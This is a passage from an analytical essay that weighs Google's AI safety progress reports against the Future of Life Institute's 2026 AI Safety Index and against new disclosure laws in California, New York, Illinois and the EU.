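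The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to a judgment of safety. Seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and organised under 37 indicators. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Google DeepMind came third with a C (2.01, where an A is 4.0), behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28).

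| Area | Google DeepMind's grade |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | B- |
| Risk assessment | C+ |
| Current harms | C |
| Safety frameworks | C |
| Governance and accountability | C- |
| Existential safety | D |

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Google a C-, or 1.76. The improvement is modest, and the institute has changed some indicators and added a reviewer to the panel since the previous edition. The reviewers praised Google's watermarking and the wider range of risks in its updated Frontier Safety Framework. They objected that it had no formal audit, that it had in effect abandoned earlier commitments to pause development, and that outsiders could not tell which internal body could stop a launch against executives' wishes. The last objection is consistent with the progress reports, which never describe a committee overruling executives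 to stop a launch.

Google might fairly object that the institute is not a neutral judge. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a careful company could disagree with that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, however, and Google's lowest grade is for its plans to control very advanced AI, where no company did better than a D+.

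The more serious limit, which the institute admits, is that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The index therefore adds expert judgment about Google's claims but very little assurance that they are accurate. Citing Google's C grade as independent confirmation of a progress report is circular, because the grade depends on assuming that such reports are truthful.

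In the responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36 per cent of the organisations surveyed named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their practices, and 33 per cent named the NIST framework. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent in a year. Having a policy and following a well-known standard are becoming common, which makes them weaker evidence that a company is unusually careful.

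### What the law now requires

Voluntary reports matter more when nothing else exists. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the institute's findings to raise the concern that companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Four laws now provide parts of such a replacement.

| Law | Timing | Main duties | What Google's yearly reports lack |
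|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk tests with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Test results and incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Incidents, and any deadline for disclosing them |
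| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | An audit |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, give regulators documents on request | Evidence that a regulator has examined |

SB 53 is the most relevant law to the progress reports because it limits what a company may say. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. A statement does not break the law if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

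The ban also covers statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, so it could apply to a voluntary report. Google published its latest one a month after the law took effect. In it, Google claims that outside scrutiny "validates" its adherence to the Frontier Safety Framework, and the ban covers that sort of statement. The claim may well be defensible, but Google now has a legal reason to be able to support it. The February 2025 report came out before the ban took effect.

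Most of the yearly report would fall outside the law, which defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An exaggerated claim about flood forecasts or unfair bias would not count. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Alphabet took in roughly every 90 seconds in 2024, when its revenue was about $350 billion. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would probably worry the company more than the fine.

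SB 53 also addresses some of the practices that make Google's reports hard to use. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If it changes its safety framework in an important way, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google had no such duty when it dropped the exclusions from its AI Principles.

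The law protects some employees who warn the authorities or their managers about catastrophic dangers. It would probably not have helped the people who told reporters about Bard, because their complaints mostly concerned lesser dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy.

New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In its progress reports, Google has never set itself a deadline for disclosing problems.

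Illinois goes furthest on assurance. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the state's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in the US to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Such audits are the element most clearly missing from everything Google has published since 2019. How much they help will depend on what auditors may see and how much of their findings becomes public. The Coalfire assessment shows that an outside firm can do detailed work of which the public sees only a single adjective.

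In Europe, safety disclosures go mainly to the regulator. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. As The Next Web reported in August 2026, the Commission can now evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than $10 billion, a far stronger incentive for accuracy than California's $1 million penalty. But much of what Google sends the Commission will not be published, so the public may benefit only indirectly.

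The three state laws require a developer to publish a safety framework but largely let the developer decide how strict it should be, so a company can comply by setting a low standard and meeting it. Legal pressure has apparently led companies, including Google, to publish fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that these appeared as legal deadlines approached but often lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

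Much of what the early progress reports covered also falls outside these laws. None of the four requires Google to publish how many projects it reviews under its AI Principles, how many it refuses, or whether its image generators favour lighter skin. The EU act bans some kinds of surveillance, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The public still depends on what Google chooses to report about weapons and about most of the surveillance work it once said it would not do.
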